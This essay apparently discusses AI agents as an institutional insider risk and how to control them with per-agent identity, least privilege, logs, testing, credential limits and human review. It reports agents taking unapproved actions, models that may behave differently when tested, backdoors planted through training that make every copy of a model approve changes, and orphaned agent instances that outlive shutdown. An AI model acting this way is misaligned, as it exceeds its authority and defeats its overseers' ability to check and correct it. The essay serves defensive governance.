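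Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells AI agents and the identity and security software that companies would use to manage them. Nadella also recommends that no important outcome depend on a single model, which would benefit Microsoft because it sells models from several developers. However, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which don't sell agents, had published similar advice on identity, privileges and monitoring in May. They were more cautious, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. By that standard, a hospital should not yet let an agent edit patients' charts.

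*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* points out that standard definitions of insider risk include unintentional harm, so an agent could meet them without malice. Schuett's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (2026) and a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) report several incidents in 2026 in which agents took actions that nobody had approved.

One objection to calling software an insider is that the term implies that it has motives. Human insiders act out of greed, revenge or fear, and nothing comparable explains why an agent deletes the wrong file. The label could also encourage managers to blame the agent when the fault lies with whoever gave it too much access.

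Access controls do not depend on motive, because they restrict what someone can do. If an agent lacks permission to delete a file, the agent can't delete it, whether the request came from a malicious employee, a misread instruction or a software fault. That isn't true of controls that work by changing what a person wants to do. An institution therefore can't manage the risks from models and people in the same way, and the memo's claim that they are "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far.

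### Identity, least privilege and logs

Identity controls for staff can be applied directly to agents. If ten agents share one account, investigators can't tell which of them made a change. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to any agent that isn't on it. The register should also name a person responsible for each agent.

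Least privilege may work better for agents than for people. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) notes that employers have long set permissions by role, because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the work. A hospital agent preparing a discharge summary could get access to one patient's chart for ten minutes, while a nurse needs the charts for a whole ward for a shift. This narrower access limits what the agent could misuse, however capable it is.

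If an agent's permissions depend on its task description, an insider might manipulate the description. Someone who writes "update the dosing guideline" into the task could obtain permission to edit guidelines unless fixed limits on the agent's role prevent it.

Common tools also make broad access the easy choice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of GitHub. With one older type of access token, an agent can use about 40 tools in every project the user can open, and 16 of those tools can make changes. A narrower token is safer, but the agent will stop more often to ask for permission.

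Checking permissions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that can't read sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. In a bank, one agent might edit applicants' incomes while another approves any application that lists a high enough income. Neither has unusual access, but anyone who controls the first can get the second to approve an application.

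Logs need to record both the agent and the person it was working for, because otherwise an insider's request may look like the agent's routine work. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to the logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The systems the agent uses, such as the account database, should produce the log, not the agent. Nadella likewise wants companies to be able to reproduce an outcome without relying on the model's account of it.

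Standards for applying these controls to AI agents are unfinished. In a draft paper for NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to tie its actions to a human authorisation. The draft proposes a project to demonstrate existing standards and imposes no requirements. Galluzzo (2026) said in a conference talk that November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses.

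### Vetting, deterrence, loyalty and dismissal

The nearest equivalents of vetting for an agent are a provenance record, which shows where its model came from and who changed it, and testing before use. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* recommends tests that imitate the agent's job and try to provoke harmful actions. An institution can test an agent far more extensively than it could test a nurse, for example by running it through 10,000 simulated cases before it handles real records.

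Test results apply only to the version tested, so the model needs to be tested again whenever the vendor updates it. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that models may behave differently during tests.

Staff may hold back from wrongdoing because they could lose their job or go to prison. This deterrence has no real equivalent for AI agents, which have no salary or liberty to lose. It can still influence the people who instruct and configure an agent, if the logs identify them. An employee who can act anonymously through an agent has less to fear than one who must use their own login.

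Loyalty means something different for an AI agent than for an employee. An agent has no debts or family, so criminals cannot blackmail it, or bribe it as they bribed Coinbase's support staff. They can instead bribe someone who edits its prompt, stored memory or training data. A loyal employee might refuse an improper order from a manager. Developers can train a model to refuse some requests too, but an agent that reliably follows instructions will also follow an insider's if the insider puts them where the agent normally receives instructions.

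Dismissing an employee removes that person from the institution, but switching off an AI agent may leave other copies of the same model running elsewhere in the institution with the same fault. It may also leave behind what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "orphaned instances", which are agents that keep working after someone has shut down the agent that started them. If the institution then installs the same model under a new name, the fault returns with it.

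South recommends treating an agent's departure like an employee's, by deleting its identity, cancelling its credentials and removing it from every system's access list. Speed matters more with an agent than with a person. An agent that makes one change a second could make 3,600 more changes if its token stayed valid for an hour after the bank withdrew its access. South suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows as well as how long it lasts. With a limit of 50, the agent could make at most 50 changes before it needed a new credential. Systems also need to check for withdrawn permissions during long tasks, a problem that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats as a distinct part of access control.

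### Why two copies are not two approvers

Separation of duties can apply to AI agents if different agents have different permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests assigning planning, reading and acting to separate agents, and says agents should not be able to change their own privileges. It also recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, plus a person when the stakes are high.

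Approval by several agents adds little protection if they all run the same model. Their parameters are identical, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and they share any backdoor. If an insider has trained the model to approve changes containing a certain phrase, every agent will approve them.

The effect of shared mistakes is easy to calculate. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share p of harmful changes, and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The share that both miss is:

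p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If each reviewer misses 10 per cent, the results are:

| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Harmful changes that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% |
| 1 (identical) | 10.0% |

The middle values come from research on forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, and it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting is a different task from reviewing changes, so the table only illustrates how much correlation could matter. Still, it suggests that a second model from another company may add much less than a second person would.

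*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing two mediocre AI reviewers with two excellent ones may therefore improve their accuracy but make their errors less independent.

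Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the others often outvoted it. An institution could let any one model block a change, but this would increase false alarms. If 15 models each wrongly blocked 2 per cent of good changes, independently of one another, together they would block 26 per cent of good changes (1 − 0.98¹⁵).

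Using models from different developers helps more against tampering than against honest mistakes, because an insider who has put a backdoor into one model probably hasn't compromised the other. Giving the second reviewer different evidence is a better way to catch honest mistakes. For example, one agent might read a proposed guideline while ordinary software compares the guideline's dose limits with a separately maintained list.

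### The strain on human review

A person is a more independent approver than another copy of the model, but people can't review work as fast as agents produce it. If an agent processes 2,000 loan applications overnight and a proper review takes eight minutes, a person would need about 267 hours to check them all.

People stop paying attention when an agent constantly asks for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. The company also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

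Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated alternative, so it had a reason to emphasise the weakness of human review. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study and may take more care with their own projects. But the decline over a session fits how most people would respond to dozens of nearly identical requests.

When the agent asked the same users to approve a whole plan, they rejected 39 per cent of its plans. This suggests that people think harder about a few substantial decisions than about many small ones. It doesn't show that they would catch 39 per cent of dangerous plans, because some of them probably just wanted a different approach.

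The bank could therefore ask people to review only the 20 applications with the most at stake, which would take under three hours. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the rest, to catch changes kept just below the threshold. The Australian Signals Directorate says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The bank could also cap the number of credit limits the agent can change in a day, so that a bad instruction given in the evening affects 50 customers by morning instead of thousands.
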